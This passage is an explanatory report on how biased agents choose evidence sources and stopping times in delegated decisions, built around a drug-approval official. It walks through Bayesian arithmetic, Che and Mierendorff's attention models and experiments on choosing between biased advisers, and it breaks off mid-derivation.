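# How biased agents gather evidence, when they stop, and what this does to decisions delegated to them

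## What is a biased agent, and what is confirmatory learning?

When people or institutions delegate a decision, they usually delegate the work of gathering evidence too. For example, a firm's owner lets a manager choose whom to hire, a minister relies on an adviser, and a foundation asks specialists which grants to fund. Economists call the party that delegates the principal and the party it delegates to the agent, which may be a person, a committee or an AI system. Often the agent initially knows no more about the case than the principal does, and is useful only because it can find things out more easily. Demski and Sappington named this arrangement "delegated expertise" in 1987.

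An agent that prefers one outcome, or already partly believes in it, can affect a decision without lying. It chooses which evidence to look for and when to stop. Two honest agents with access to the same evidence can reach different decisions because they made those choices differently. The mathematical study of when to stop goes back to Abraham Wald's 1947 work on how long a decision maker should collect data before acting. Most of the work on which source to consult along the way is more recent.

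### The drug official

Suppose an official decides, on behalf of a health agency, whether to approve a new drug. The drug either works or does not, and nobody knows which. This unknown fact is called the state. The official's prior is the probability she assigns to the drug working before she sees any evidence, and her posterior is the probability she assigns afterwards.

Bayes' rule connects the prior and the posterior. Suppose her prior is 0.4, and she can run a small trial that a working drug passes 80% of the time and a useless one passes 20% of the time. Out of 100 such drugs, on average 40 work, and 32 of those pass. The other 60 do not work, but 12 of them pass anyway. So 44 drugs pass, and her posterior after a pass is 32/44, about 0.73. After a failure it is 8/56, about 0.14. The calculation is quicker with odds, the ratio of the probability that the drug works to the probability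 that it does not. Her prior odds are 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. A working drug is four times as likely as a useless one to pass, and a useless one is four times as likely to fail, so a pass multiplies the odds by four and a failure divides them by four.

A pass comes up 44% of the time and a failure 56%, and if she weights the two posteriors by those chances, she gets her prior of 0.4 again. The same is true of every trial she could run, so someone who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect to become more convinced on average, however slanted the source. She can, however, choose how the possible changes in her belief are distributed. One source may usually raise her confidence a little and occasionally lower it drastically, while another may usually lower it a little and occasionally raise it drastically.

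### Wanting it to work and believing that it works

An agent can lean towards approval for two reasons. The simpler one to model is preference bias, an extra payoff that the agent gets from one decision whatever the state. Suppose the agency and the official both get 1 from a right decision (approving a drug that works, or rejecting one that does not) and −1 from a wrong one. The official, but not the agency, also gets a bonus Δ whenever she approves, perhaps because approvals help her career.

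| The official's payoff | Drug works | Drug does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1 + Δ | −1 + Δ |
| Reject | −1 | 1 |

The official's payoffs in this table come from *Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information* (Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova, 2025). In that paper's model, the principal also gets a bonus of the same size for the opposite decision, but the agency here gets no bonus.

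Let *p* be the probability that the drug works. Approving brings the official, on average, *p*(1 + Δ) + (1 − *p*)(−1 + Δ), which simplifies to 2*p* − 1 + Δ. Rejecting brings her 1 − 2*p*. Approval is at least as good when 2*p* − 1 + Δ ≥ 1 − 2*p*, that is, when

*p* ≥ (2 − Δ)/4.

With no bonus the cut-off is 0.5, and with Δ = 0.5 it falls to 0.375. So if the drug has a 0.4 chance of working and the official must decide without gathering more evidence, she approves it, because approval is worth 0.3 to her and rejection 0.2. The agency would have rejected it, since approval is worth −0.2 to the agency and rejection 0.2.

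At Δ = 2 the cut-off reaches zero and the official would approve any drug. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova keep Δ at 1 or below, so the cut-off is never lower than 0.25 and she still rejects a drug that she knows to be useless. At Δ = 0.5, for example, approving such a drug would give her −0.5 and rejecting it would give her 1. She and the agency therefore disagree only when they are uncertain whether a drug works, which makes this kind of bias hard to detect from any single decision.

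An official with belief bias has no bonus and wants exactly what the agency wants, but her prior leans further towards one state than the agency's does. She can still behave like an official with a bonus. The official with Δ = 0.5 approves once the odds reach 0.375/0.625, or 0.6, while someone with no bonus waits until they reach 1. Multiplying the prior odds by 1/0.6 makes up the difference. Starting from the agency's prior of 0.4, that gives odds of 10/9, a prior of about 0.53. An official who starts at 0.53 with no bonus will approve after exactly the same evidence as one who starts at 0.4 with the bonus.

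That calculation takes the evidence as fixed. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for agents who choose their own evidence. It uses a "rational inattention" model, in which evidence costs more the more uncertainty it removes. For every preference bias, some prior belief produces the same choice probabilities, and vice versa. An outsider who sees only how often the official approves therefore cannot tell whether she wanted the drug approved or already believed it worked. The proof assumes that every right decision is worth the same to the agent and every wrong one is equally bad. With other payoffs, the equivalence can fail.

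The distinction between biased beliefs and biased incentives still affects what the principal can do. An official whose bias comes from her beliefs may change her mind if the agency explains its reasons for a lower prior, but arguments about the drug won't remove the incentive created by a bonus.

### What evidence is worth

Evidence is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. Ilinov and colleagues begin with the barest case, an agent who gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and who can pay to learn the truth outright. Let μ be its prior for one of the two states. Without learning anything, the agent picks the likelier state and is right with probability max(μ, 1 − μ). Once it knows the truth it is always right. Learning is therefore worth

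1 − max(μ, 1 − μ).

The value of learning the truth is 0.5 at μ = 0.5 and 0.1 at μ = 0.9. If learning it costs 0.2, the undecided agent investigates and the confident one does not, though they have the same goal and tools. Belief bias therefore affects whether an official investigates as well as the final choice, because an official who is surer than the agency sees less point in checking.

Preference bias has a less even effect. If an official would approve on present evidence, learning the truth changes her decision only if the drug is useless, which has probability 1 − *p*. Her payoff then rises from −1 + Δ to 1, so knowing the truth is worth (1 − *p*)(2 − Δ) to her. At *p* = 0.75, this is 0.5 with no bonus and 0.375 with Δ = 0.5, so the bonus gives her less reason to learn the truth. If she would reject on present evidence, the truth matters only if the drug works, and knowing it is worth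 *p*(2 + Δ), which rises with the bonus. At *p* = 0.3, this is 0.6 without the bonus and 0.75 with Δ = 0.5. The biased official therefore searches more than the agency would when the evidence so far is against approval, and less when it favors approval.

When evidence is imperfect, the official can lose all interest in gathering it. If the drug in the small trial has a 0.75 chance of working, a failed trial would cut the odds from 3 to 0.75, a probability of about 0.43. The agency would then reject the drug, so running the trial raises the agency's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.6. The official with Δ = 0.5 would still approve at 0.43, so no result can change her decision and she has no reason to run the trial even if it is free.

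### Three meanings of "confirmatory"

Calling that official's behaviour "confirmation bias" would be ambiguous, because "confirmation" and "confirmatory" have several meanings in the work on this subject, and two of them are nearly opposite.

In psychology, "biased" and "confirmatory" describe a tendency to choose tests, or interpret evidence, in ways that favour one's own hypothesis. The classic experiment is in Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). He told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three. He told them whether each set fitted, and asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, most often with something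 like "increasing by two", and one never announced a rule. The students who got it wrong had tried 3.7 sets on average, nearly all consistent with their guess. Those who got it right had tried eight on average, many of which did not fit their guess.

Wason saw this as a failure to look for disproof. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought he had confused that failure with the students' use of a positive test strategy, which means trying cases that should fit if the guess is right. Whether this strategy can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Every set that increases by two is also an increasing set, so in Wason's task a positive test could never get the answer "no". If the rule had been "three even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have refuted "increasing by two". If it had been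 "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have refuted that guess. This seems right, and it makes Wason's result weak evidence that people avoid refutation, since he had picked a rule on which an otherwise sensible habit was bound to fail.

The dispute continues. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) points to simulations in which a moderate confirmation bias can help groups make decisions, depending on how scarce resources are.

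How an agent reads evidence is separate from how it chooses evidence. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) defines an agent's reading of two conflicting results as confirmatory if its probability for some state is higher after seeing both than it was before. In the drug example, one pass and one failure multiply the odds by four and then divide them by four, so an official who starts at 0.4 should still be at 0.4. If she ends up higher, her reading is confirmatory.

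One line of economic models uses "confirmatory" to describe a search strategy that involves no misreading of evidence. In *Optimal Sequential Decision with Limited Attention*, Che and Mierendorff (2016) studied a decision maker who divides attention over time between two sources, each able to prove a different one of two possible states. They called looking for proof of the more likely state a confirmatory strategy, and looking for proof of the less likely state a contradictory strategy.

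Suppose the official thinks the drug has a 0.7 chance of working, and that either search finds its proof half the time when there is proof to find. If she looks for proof that the drug works and finds nothing, her probability drops to 0.35/0.65, about 0.54. If she looks for proof that it fails and finds nothing, her probability rises to 0.7/0.85, about 0.82. So the "contradictory" searcher usually ends up surer of what she already thought, which is roughly what most people mean by confirmation bias.

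Che and Mierendorff later changed the names. In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018), they call the search for proof of the unlikelier state own-biased learning, because the source usually supports what the agent already believes and only occasionally proves it wrong. They call the search for proof of the likelier state opposite-biased learning. "Bias" here describes how often a source favours one state, not whether it is dishonest. This report uses these names from here on, though Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova still call own-biased learning "contradictory learning".

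A third group of writers uses "confirmatory" for learning that favours the option that initially looked best. Ren (2018), in *Consumer Attention Allocation and Firm Strategies*, applies it to shoppers who search more for information that fits their existing beliefs before buying. Psychologists use a related term, selective exposure, which *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* describes as seeking information that supports the preferred alternative.

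Below, "confirmatory learning" always has this third meaning. The agent gathers information mostly about the option it already favours, and so usually ends by choosing it. We can measure this by comparing the agent's choices with those it would make if it knew the truth. Suppose the official at 0.7 gets no bonus and searches once for proof that the drug fails before deciding. Out of 100 such drugs, 70 work and 30 do not. She finds proof against 15 of the 30 and approves the other 85. Had she known the truth, she would have approved only the 70 that work. She therefore approves 15 useless drugs, even though Δ is zero and her prior is correct.

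## When is it best to consult a source that agrees with you?

For every 100 drugs she considered, the official who searched for proof that the drug fails approved 15 useless ones. Had she searched for proof that the drug works, she would have approved all 100, including 30 useless ones, because she would have leaned towards approval even after finding nothing. If she can consult only one source, the most useful is often one that leans towards what she already believes. Here that is the search for proof of failure, which supports approval whenever it finds nothing.

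### The rule for a single choice

Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, work out when it is best to consult a source that agrees with you. In their model, a person has to guess which of two states is true, gains only from a right guess, and can first consult one of two experts. Each expert has a favourite state, which they report only if they don't know the truth. Otherwise they report the truth. The chance that an expert does not know the truth is λ, so a lower λ means a more reliable expert.

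Suppose the agency has two reviewers and the official has time to hear one. The optimist passes every drug he knows nothing about, and the sceptic condemns every drug he knows nothing about. Let π be her prior for the state she thinks likelier, here that the drug works, and write λₐ for the optimist, who agrees with her, and λₒ for the sceptic, who opposes her. The optimist misleads her only if the drug is useless and he does not know it, which has probability (1 − π)λₐ. The sceptic misleads her only if the drug works and he does not know it, which has probability πλₒ. If she does what her reviewer recommends, she is right with probability

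1 − (1 − π)λₐ with the optimist, and 1 − πλₒ with the sceptic.

The sceptic is therefore the better choice only when

λₒ < λₐ(1 − π)/π.

Because π is above 0.5, the factor (1 − π)/π is below 1, so she should always consult the optimist if the reviewers are equally reliable. The surer she is, the better informed the sceptic has to be to be worth consulting instead. He must be ignorant less than two-thirds as often as the optimist at π = 0.6, less than a quarter as often at 0.8, and less than a nineteenth as often at 0.95.

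The sceptic can also be so unreliable that she should ignore him when he condemns a drug. After he condemns it, the odds that the drug works are πλₒ to 1 − π, so if λₒ is at least (1 − π)/π, approval is still at least as good a bet as rejection. His advice then can't improve her decision, and she is right with probability π, the same as without him.

If π = 0.8 and λ = 0.5 for both reviewers, 80 of every 100 drugs work. The optimist passes all 80 and catches 10 of the 20 useless ones, so a decision maker who follows him is right 90 times. The sceptic rejects all 20 useless drugs but also 40 that work. Since two-thirds of the drugs he rejects work, she should approve them anyway, and she is right 80 times. The optimist's approval only raises her belief that a drug works from 0.8 to about 0.89, and she would have approved it without him. He is useful because of his 10 rejections. He rejects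 a drug only when he knows it fails, so each rejection is proof.

Now suppose π = 0.6, λₐ = 0.7 and λₒ = 0.3. The optimist passes 28 of the 40 useless drugs, so a decision-maker who follows his advice is right 72 times out of 100. The sceptic rejects 18 of the 60 good ones, so if she follows his advice she is right 82 times. She does better with the sceptic here because he is much better informed and she has no strong opinion for him to overcome.

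### Earlier arguments, and a side effect

The idea is older than this model. In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that a rational decision maker should sometimes choose biased advice even when it costs no less than other advice and has no value in itself. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this argument to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers that a neutral adviser's recommendation would not reveal. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, made the complementary argument that someone with a strong prior gains little from an adviser who is quick to recommend the alternative.

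Suen also pointed out that if everyone prefers like-minded advisers, advice will tend to reinforce what people already think, and opinions can polarise. Suppose one official puts a drug at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.2, and each hears the reviewer who leans her way, with λ = 0.5 for both. Half the time, the official who is wrong learns the truth. The other half, her reviewer knows nothing and both officials hear what they expected. They end at about 0.89 and 0.11, further apart than they began, even though each made the best use of her one consultation.

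Che and Mierendorff reach the same rule for sources that produce either proof or nothing. If the sources are equally good and the agent can consult only one, once, own-biased learning is best, though this can change when she has time to consult more. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* also reaches the rule, using quantum probability, in which two observations need not have a joint probability distribution. The best single source in that model is neutral when the two hypotheses are equally likely and leans further towards the likelier one as the prior strengthens. Near certainty, this source, like the optimist, never wrongly rejects the likelier hypothesis. The result depends on a particular menu of sources, so it illustrates the rule more than it independently supports it.

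### Equally reliable in what sense?

So far we have compared reviewers with the same λ, meaning they are ignorant equally often. The answer can reverse if we instead compare reviewers who are wrong equally often.

*Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information Providers* (Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz, 2020) models an agent who can consult several independent sources, with sensors and social media users in mind. Each source's average rate of false reports is fixed. Under mild conditions, the best set consists entirely of sources slanted as far as possible against the more likely state.

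At π = 0.8, an optimist with λ = 0.5 and a sceptic with λ = 0.125 each give a false report 10% of the time, so the official does equally well with either. With two independent sceptics, she errs only if the drug works and both wrongly condemn it, which happens 1.25% of the time. With two independent optimists, she errs only if the drug is useless and both miss it, which happens 5% of the time. With two neutral reviewers, each wrong 10% of the time whether or not the drug works, she errs 4.6% of the time.

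This is consistent with Montanari and Nunnari, because the sceptics here are ignorant a quarter as often as the optimists. If all the reviewers have λ = 0.5, she is right 95% of the time with two optimists, 80% with two sceptics, and 90% with one of each, which is no better than with a single optimist. The agency would need to know how often each reviewer is informed, as well as how often he is wrong, before criticising an official's choice of reviewer.

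### Do people follow the rule?

Montanari and Nunnari tested their rule in 2017 on 201 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for studies. In each of five rounds, a computer drew a ball from an urn of ten blue and red balls, and participants guessed its colour. They knew the mix in the urn, and earned a dollar if their guess was correct in one randomly chosen round. Before guessing, they had to consult either a Blue Expert, who said "blue" when they did not know the colour, or a Red Expert, who said "red" when they did not know. Participants knew how often each expert did not know the colour. Blue was always more likely, so the Blue Expert was the source that agreed with them. Each participant played under one of four conditions. The accuracy figures below are the model's predictions for someone who makes the best use of the expert's report.

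| Chance of blue | λ of agreeing expert | λ of opposing expert | Accuracy with agreeing expert | Accuracy with opposing expert | Decisions to consult agreeing expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 70% | 66.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 80% | 70.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 72% | 82% | 24.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 86% | 80% | 24.3% |

Most choices were right in the first three conditions, but three-quarters were wrong in the last. The opposing expert was more reliable, but with the chance of blue at 0.8, he was the better choice only if his λ was below 0.175, and it was 0.3. Participants seem to have picked the more reliable expert and ignored the chance of blue, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Raising that chance from 0.6 to 0.8 made no detectable difference to whom they consulted. This led them to consult the opposing expert when they should have consulted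 the agreeing one, whereas people who simply like to hear that they are right would be expected to make the opposite mistake.

Participants also made poor use of the experts' reports. A "red" from the Blue Expert proves the answer is red, yet across all conditions participants acted on it only 82.8% of the time. A source that usually agrees with you helps only when it disagrees, so they lost about a sixth of its value. In the last condition, they guessed 3.4 percentage points less accurately than if they had always said "blue". This shortfall could be chance (standard error 3.9 points), but choosing the right expert and using the report correctly would have gained them 7.7 points.

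When the experts were equally reliable, participants chose the one who agreed with them in about two-thirds of decisions. The first two rows don't distinguish participants who had worked out the rule from those who always match their source to their prior, because both would choose the agreeing expert.

### Sources that distort and sources that omit

In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) separated these explanations by adding a kind of source for which the opposite rule holds. The optimist and the sceptic distort by sometimes reporting something false. The added sources never report anything false, but they leave things out.

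When biased sources omit findings but never report false ones, the better source is the one slanted against the reader's prior. Suppose a friendly bulletin reports that a drug works 70% of the time when that is true, and that it is useless only 30% of the time when that is true. A watchdog bulletin reports success 30% of the time and failure 70% of the time. Otherwise, both print nothing. An official who thinks the drug has an 80% chance of working should read the watchdog and approve the drug unless it reports a failure. She is then wrong only if the drug is useless and the watchdog doesn't report it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. With the friendly bulletin, she would be wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%.

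In both cases the official should choose the source most likely to prove the unlikely state when it is true. If the sources distort, that is the agreeing source, because it never reports the unlikely state by mistake. If they omit, it is the opposing source, because it mostly reports the unlikely state.

Whether a source agrees with someone also depends on how sources are classified. If the watchdog prints nothing, the official's belief rises from 0.8 to about 0.9. Che and Mierendorff classify sources by the direction in which silence moves belief, so by their definition reading the watchdog is own-biased learning. Charness and colleagues classify sources by the state they tend to reveal, so by their definition the watchdog is biased against the prior.

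The experiment had 344 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each saw an urn of 20 orange and green balls, chose one of two computerised advisers, and guessed the colour of a ball, with $10 at stake in one random round. The more likely colour and its probability (0.7, 0.75 or 0.8) changed from round to round. In six rounds the advisers distorted, giving a false report 30% of the time when the ball was not the colour they favoured. In another six they omitted reports, with the same 70% and 30% rates as the bulletins. In two control rounds, one adviser was clearly more informative than the other.

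Participants chose the better adviser 89% of the time in the control rounds, 64% when the advisers distorted and 52% when they omitted. So they understood the task but had great trouble comparing opposite slants, and did little better than chance when the advisers omitted.

The errors had a pattern. Charness and colleagues looked at each person's 12 choices and identified four rules:

- optimal: take the agreeing adviser when advisers distort and the opposing one when they omit;
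- confirmation-seeking: always take the agreeing adviser;
- contradiction-seeking: always take the opposing adviser;
- certainty-seeking: take the adviser most likely to give a conclusive report, which here is the worse adviser every time.

With two slips in 12 allowed, 70% of participants fitted one of the rules, compared with about 8% of simulated participants who chose at random. Of those who fitted, 35% were optimal, 35% confirmation-seeking, 17% contradiction-seeking and 13% certainty-seeking. So roughly a quarter of all participants followed the rule of always seeking agreement, which was the right choice in half of the rounds. They achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing from the urn alone, while the optimal group achieved 91%.

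Wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the participants' choices of adviser. They had no stake in the colour of a ball, and the favoured colour kept changing, so they had no settled opinion to protect. Misreading the advisers' reports does not explain much either. Charness and colleagues assigned advisers to 158 of the participants and asked for their beliefs after each possible report. Participants whose stated beliefs implied the right ranking of the advisers were hardly more likely to have chosen the right adviser.

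Participants could usually describe what they were doing. Asked to advise a future participant, confirmation-seekers often recommended the adviser who is most accurate about the likelier colour. This overlooks that a report matters only if it changes the guess. Participants who did well on reasoning tests were more likely to choose optimally. In the top quarter of scores, 52% chose optimally and 14% sought confirmation, while in the bottom quarter 13% chose optimally and 30% sought confirmation. Confirmation-seeking in this experiment looks like an honest mistake about probability.

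Consulting a source that agrees with you is one habit among several. *Beyond Value* (Llorente-Saguer, Oliveros and Zultan, 2023) found that participants preferred a symmetric source to an asymmetric one and overestimated how useful it was. *The value of and demand for diverse news sources* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2025) found that people given openly polarised signals used fairly sophisticated rules of thumb to counter the slant.

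### What the choice reveals about motives

Suppose the agency notices that its official always consults the optimist. She may have worked out that he is the better choice, or she may be a confirmation-seeker who has never thought about whether his reports could change her mind. She may also want the drug approved.

Comparing officials with and without the bonus from the first section shows when the last of these would make a visible difference. At π = 0.8 and λ = 0.5 for both reviewers, an official with no bonus chooses the optimist, and so does one with Δ = 0.5, so the agency can't infer her motives from her choice. At π = 0.6, with λₐ = 0.7 for the optimist and λₒ = 0.3 for the sceptic, the unbiased official chooses the sceptic. The official with the bonus chooses the optimist, who is worth 0.88 to her on average against the sceptic's 0.85, because the optimist lets her approve 88 drugs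 in 100 and the sceptic only 42. Even then the agency could not be sure that she wants approval, because an official with no bonus whose initial π was 0.71 would also choose the optimist. She would choose the sceptic only if his λ were below about 0.29, and here it is 0.3.

Research on news has the same difficulty. People tend to read outlets that share their politics, but this may be because they enjoy agreement or because they think those outlets are more accurate. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) tried to separate these motives by changing what American voters believed about one newspaper, the *Boston Herald*. An official report had estimated that a minimum wage bill would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Some voters learned of a *Herald* article that covered both figures, and others of a different *Herald* article that covered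 only the job losses. All could then sign up for a free newsletter of the newspaper's articles. A second experiment tested left-wing slant in the same way, using coverage of a Republican healthcare plan.

Biden voters signed up for the newsletter 8.6 percentage points less often when it had a right-wing slant, from a base of 18.1%. When it had a left-wing slant, they signed up only 2.6 points less often, a difference that could be chance. Trump voters signed up 5.2 points less often when the slant was left-wing, from a base of 19.1%, and no less often when it was right-wing. Biden voters thought either slant made the newsletter less accurate, by similar amounts, so they should have turned away from both if they cared only about accuracy. Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy and the wish for confirmation count about equally.

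That result is better evidence of a taste for agreement than anything in the urn experiments, where participants had no reason to like one answer more than another. However, a reader's rating of a paper's accuracy does not measure how useful the paper is to her, and by Montanari and Nunnari's rule a slant towards her prior reduces its usefulness less than an equal slant against it. When Chopra and colleagues asked people why they had or had not signed up, few gave reasons of this kind, though people can follow a sensible rule without being able to state it. The evidence is also weaker for Trump voters, because the difference between their reactions to the two slants is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.07).

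## Why would an agent stop looking before it knows the truth?

So far the official has consulted one source, once. Usually she can keep looking, so she also has to decide when to stop.

### Wald's problem

Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis ran into this question during the Second World War, as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how it led Abraham Wald to invent sequential analysis, the study of tests that can end at any point. The test in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) updates the odds after each observation and stops as soon as they reach an upper or a lower bound. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) states the problem more generally. At each stage the decision maker either acts, with a loss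 if the action is wrong, or pays for more information.

In the small trial from the first section, a pass multiplies the odds by four and a failure divides them by four. Suppose the official has no bonus and starts with a probability of 0.5 that approving is right. She gets 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, and each trial lowers her payoff by 0.12. After one pass the probability is 0.8, and approving is worth 0.6. If she keeps testing until passes and failures differ by two, she can expect about 0.65 after subtracting 0.12 for each further trial, so she continues. After two passes the probability is 16/17, or about 0.94, and approving is worth 0.88. Even learning the truth for certain would now add slightly less than the 0.12 that another trial would subtract, so she approves.

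She runs about three trials on average and makes the wrong decision one time in 17. If each trial cost 0.2, she would stop after the first and be wrong one time in five. In both cases she stops because removing the remaining doubt would cost more than it is worth.

An official who started at 0.8 would need about two trials instead of three, but she would stop at the same two beliefs, so she would also be wrong once in 17. In this kind of model, the prior affects whether and how long the official looks, but not how reliable her decision is once she has looked. When she can choose what to look for, the prior affects reliability too.

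### What silence does to a belief

In Che and Mierendorff's version of Wald's stopping problem, the official can divide her attention at every moment between looking for proof that the drug works and looking for proof that it fails. Suppose that when proof exists, a full-time search takes a year on average to find it and is equally likely to succeed on any day.

Say she spends a time *t* looking for proof that the drug fails and finds nothing. A drug that works always produces this silence, while a useless one produces it with probability e^(−*t*). Her odds that the drug works are therefore e^*t* times what they were, which is 1.65 times after six months and 2.72 times after a year. If she looks for proof that it works, silence lowers the odds at the same rate. When she splits her time equally, silence is equally likely in both states and her belief stays put. In general, if α is the share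 of her attention that goes to looking for proof that the drug works, her belief changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −(2α − 1)*p*(1 − *p*)

until proof arrives.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that a useless drug gets past her. Over a time *t* that chance is e^(−*t*), and her odds grow by a factor of e^*t*, so

chance of missing a useless drug = starting odds ÷ stopping odds.

If she starts at even odds and stops when they reach 9 to 1, one useless drug in nine gets through.

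### Three policies

Che and Mierendorff proved that, for any prior the official holds, one of three policies is best, and she never has a reason to switch to another partway through.

The agent can decide at once, or she can learn in one of two ways. In own-biased learning, finding nothing makes her more confident, until she is sure enough to act without conclusive evidence. For example, a mathematician who believes her proof is correct may look for errors for a while before publishing it. In opposite-biased learning, finding nothing makes her less confident, until she reaches a middle belief. She then splits her attention equally and waits for conclusive evidence for as long as it takes.

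An agent using own-biased learning should stop when further search is no longer worth its cost. Suppose that searching costs 0.2 a year and she does not discount the future. If she believes with probability *p* that the drug works, a short further search of length *t* finds proof of failure with probability (1 − *p*)*t*. Finding it turns a wrong approval into a right rejection, which is worth 2, so the search has an expected benefit of 2(1 − *p*)*t* and costs 0.2*t*. She should therefore stop and approve when 2(1 − *p*) falls to 0.2, at *p* = 0.9. By the same reasoning, she should reject at *p* = 0.1 if she has been looking for proof that the drug works.

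Opposite-biased learning never ends in a mistake, because she acts only on proof, but it can take a long time. Own-biased learning has a time limit, and she pays for it with some wrong decisions. The price of searching settles which is better. With payoffs of 1 and −1 and no discounting, the cut-offs are as follows:

- if searching costs 1 a year or more, she decides at once whatever she believes;
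- if it costs between about 0.24 and 1, she uses own-biased learning unless she is already sure enough to decide;
- if it costs less than about 0.24, she also uses opposite-biased learning, but only at moderate beliefs.

At a cost of 0.2, she decides at once if her belief is below 0.1 or above 0.9. She uses opposite-biased learning if her belief is between about 0.215 and 0.785, and own-biased learning if it is between 0.1 and about 0.215 or between about 0.785 and 0.9. These last two ranges are next to the stopping points, where a short search is enough to finish and proof would remove little uncertainty.

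This seems to conflict with the rule for a single consultation, which always favoured the agreeing source when both were equally good. The difference comes from having time for a second search, as a two-period example from Che and Mierendorff shows. The official starts with a 0.7 probability that the drug works and can search twice. Each search lowers her payoff by 0.125 and finds the proof she is looking for 85% of the time when that proof exists. If she looks for proof of failure and finds none, the probability rises to 0.94 and a second search is not worthwhile, so she approves the drug. This plan leads to the wrong decision 4.5% of the time. If she looks for proof that the drug works and finds none, the probability falls to 0.26 and it is worth looking for the same proof again. She is then wrong only when a working drug escapes both searches, which happens 1.6% of the time. After subtracting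 the cost of searching, her expected payoff is 0.793 from the second plan and 0.785 from the first. With time for only one search, looking for proof that the drug works would give her just 0.665, because she would have to reject every drug for which she found none.

So a deadline should push people towards sources that agree with them. Che and Mierendorff only conjecture this for their full model, but they point out that Stroud found, in a 2004 survey of American voters, that partisan news consumption grew as the election approached.

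### Sceptics and believers

The table gives the official's results at a cost of 0.2 a year, for five different priors.

| Prior that the drug works | What she does | Chance of a wrong decision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | splits her search equally | 0 | 2 years |
| 0.75 | looks for proof that it works | 0 | 1.8 years |
| 0.8 | looks for proof that it fails | 8.9% | 0.76 years |
| 0.85 | looks for proof that it fails | 9.4% | 0.45 years |
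| 0.95 | approves at once | 5% | none |

Che and Mierendorff call the officials near the middle sceptics and the surer ones believers. A sceptic decides later and more accurately than a believer. The jump between 0.75 and 0.8 occurs even though the two officials barely disagree about the drug and the choice between policies hardly matters to either of them (to the official at 0.8, opposite-biased learning would be worth 0.665 and own-biased learning 0.670). But the choice of official could matter a great deal to someone who cares about accuracy and does not bear the cost of the search.

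The believer's mistakes also all go the same way. She never rejects a drug that works, since she rejects only on proof.

The payoffs affect where the agent looks as well as when she stops. Che and Mierendorff illustrate this with two American juries. A grand jury, which decides whether to indict a suspect, mostly worries about letting a guilty one go, while a trial jury mostly worries about convicting an innocent one. Each jury's payoff is 1 for a right decision, −1 for the worse mistake and 0 for the other, with a search cost of 0.2. The grand jury indicts once the probability of guilt reaches 0.8 and drops the case at 0.1, while the trial jury convicts at 0.9 and acquits at 0.2. Over most of the range in between, the grand jury looks for proof of innocence and indicts if it finds none, while the trial jury looks for proof of guilt and acquits if it finds none. Presumably we want the two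 juries to differ. An unequal stopping rule is a problem for a principal only when the agent's payoffs differ from the principal's.

### Echo chambers without a taste for agreement

Che and Mierendorff themselves apply their model mainly to news. The official becomes a voter choosing between a left-wing and a right-wing candidate, and the sources become outlets. A right-wing outlet usually favours the right and prints something that helps the left only when the evidence is conclusive. A left-wing outlet does the reverse.

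If news is only moderately informative for the effort it takes, every voter who follows it reads outlets on her own side. She usually becomes surer of her view until she stops reading and votes, and opinions polarise for the reason Suen gave. Suppose a voter believes with probability 0.8 that the right-wing candidate is better for her, and would stop reading at 0.9. If the left-wing candidate is in fact better for her, there is a 44% chance that she never finds out (her starting odds of 4 to 1 divided by her stopping odds of 9 to 1).

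If news is highly informative, partisans still read the outlet that shares their bias, but moderates read the opposing one. A voter who leans slightly right reads the left-wing outlet because it would print something favourable to the right only if the evidence were solid. When it prints no such news, she becomes less sure of her view, ends up reading both sides, and eventually learns the truth. Che and Mierendorff call this an "anti-echo-chamber" effect and present it as new.

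The prediction that moderates read outlets on the other side is also more useful for testing the model, because the taste for agreement that the *Boston Herald* experiments point to would send partisans to their own side but would not send moderates to the other. Che and Mierendorff cite evidence that a significant number of people follow outlets with different slants, but people could do this for other reasons. In an extension of the model where several outlets together teach a reader more than one does, readers mix their sources at a wide range of beliefs.

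### An official who wants to approve

Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova study a version of Che and Mierendorff's model in which the agent, like the official, gets a bonus Δ for approving. Searching is free in their version, but the agent discounts the future at a rate *r*, so a payoff received after a time *t* is worth e^(−*rt*) of what it would be worth now. Proof arrives at rate 1, as before.

Her stopping thresholds come from comparing one more moment of searching with deciding now. Say she is looking for proof of failure. Approving now is worth 2*p* − 1 + Δ, so waiting costs her *r*(2*p* − 1 + Δ) per unit of time. Searching finds proof of failure at the rate 1 − *p*, and each find is worth 2 − Δ to her. She stops when the two are equal:

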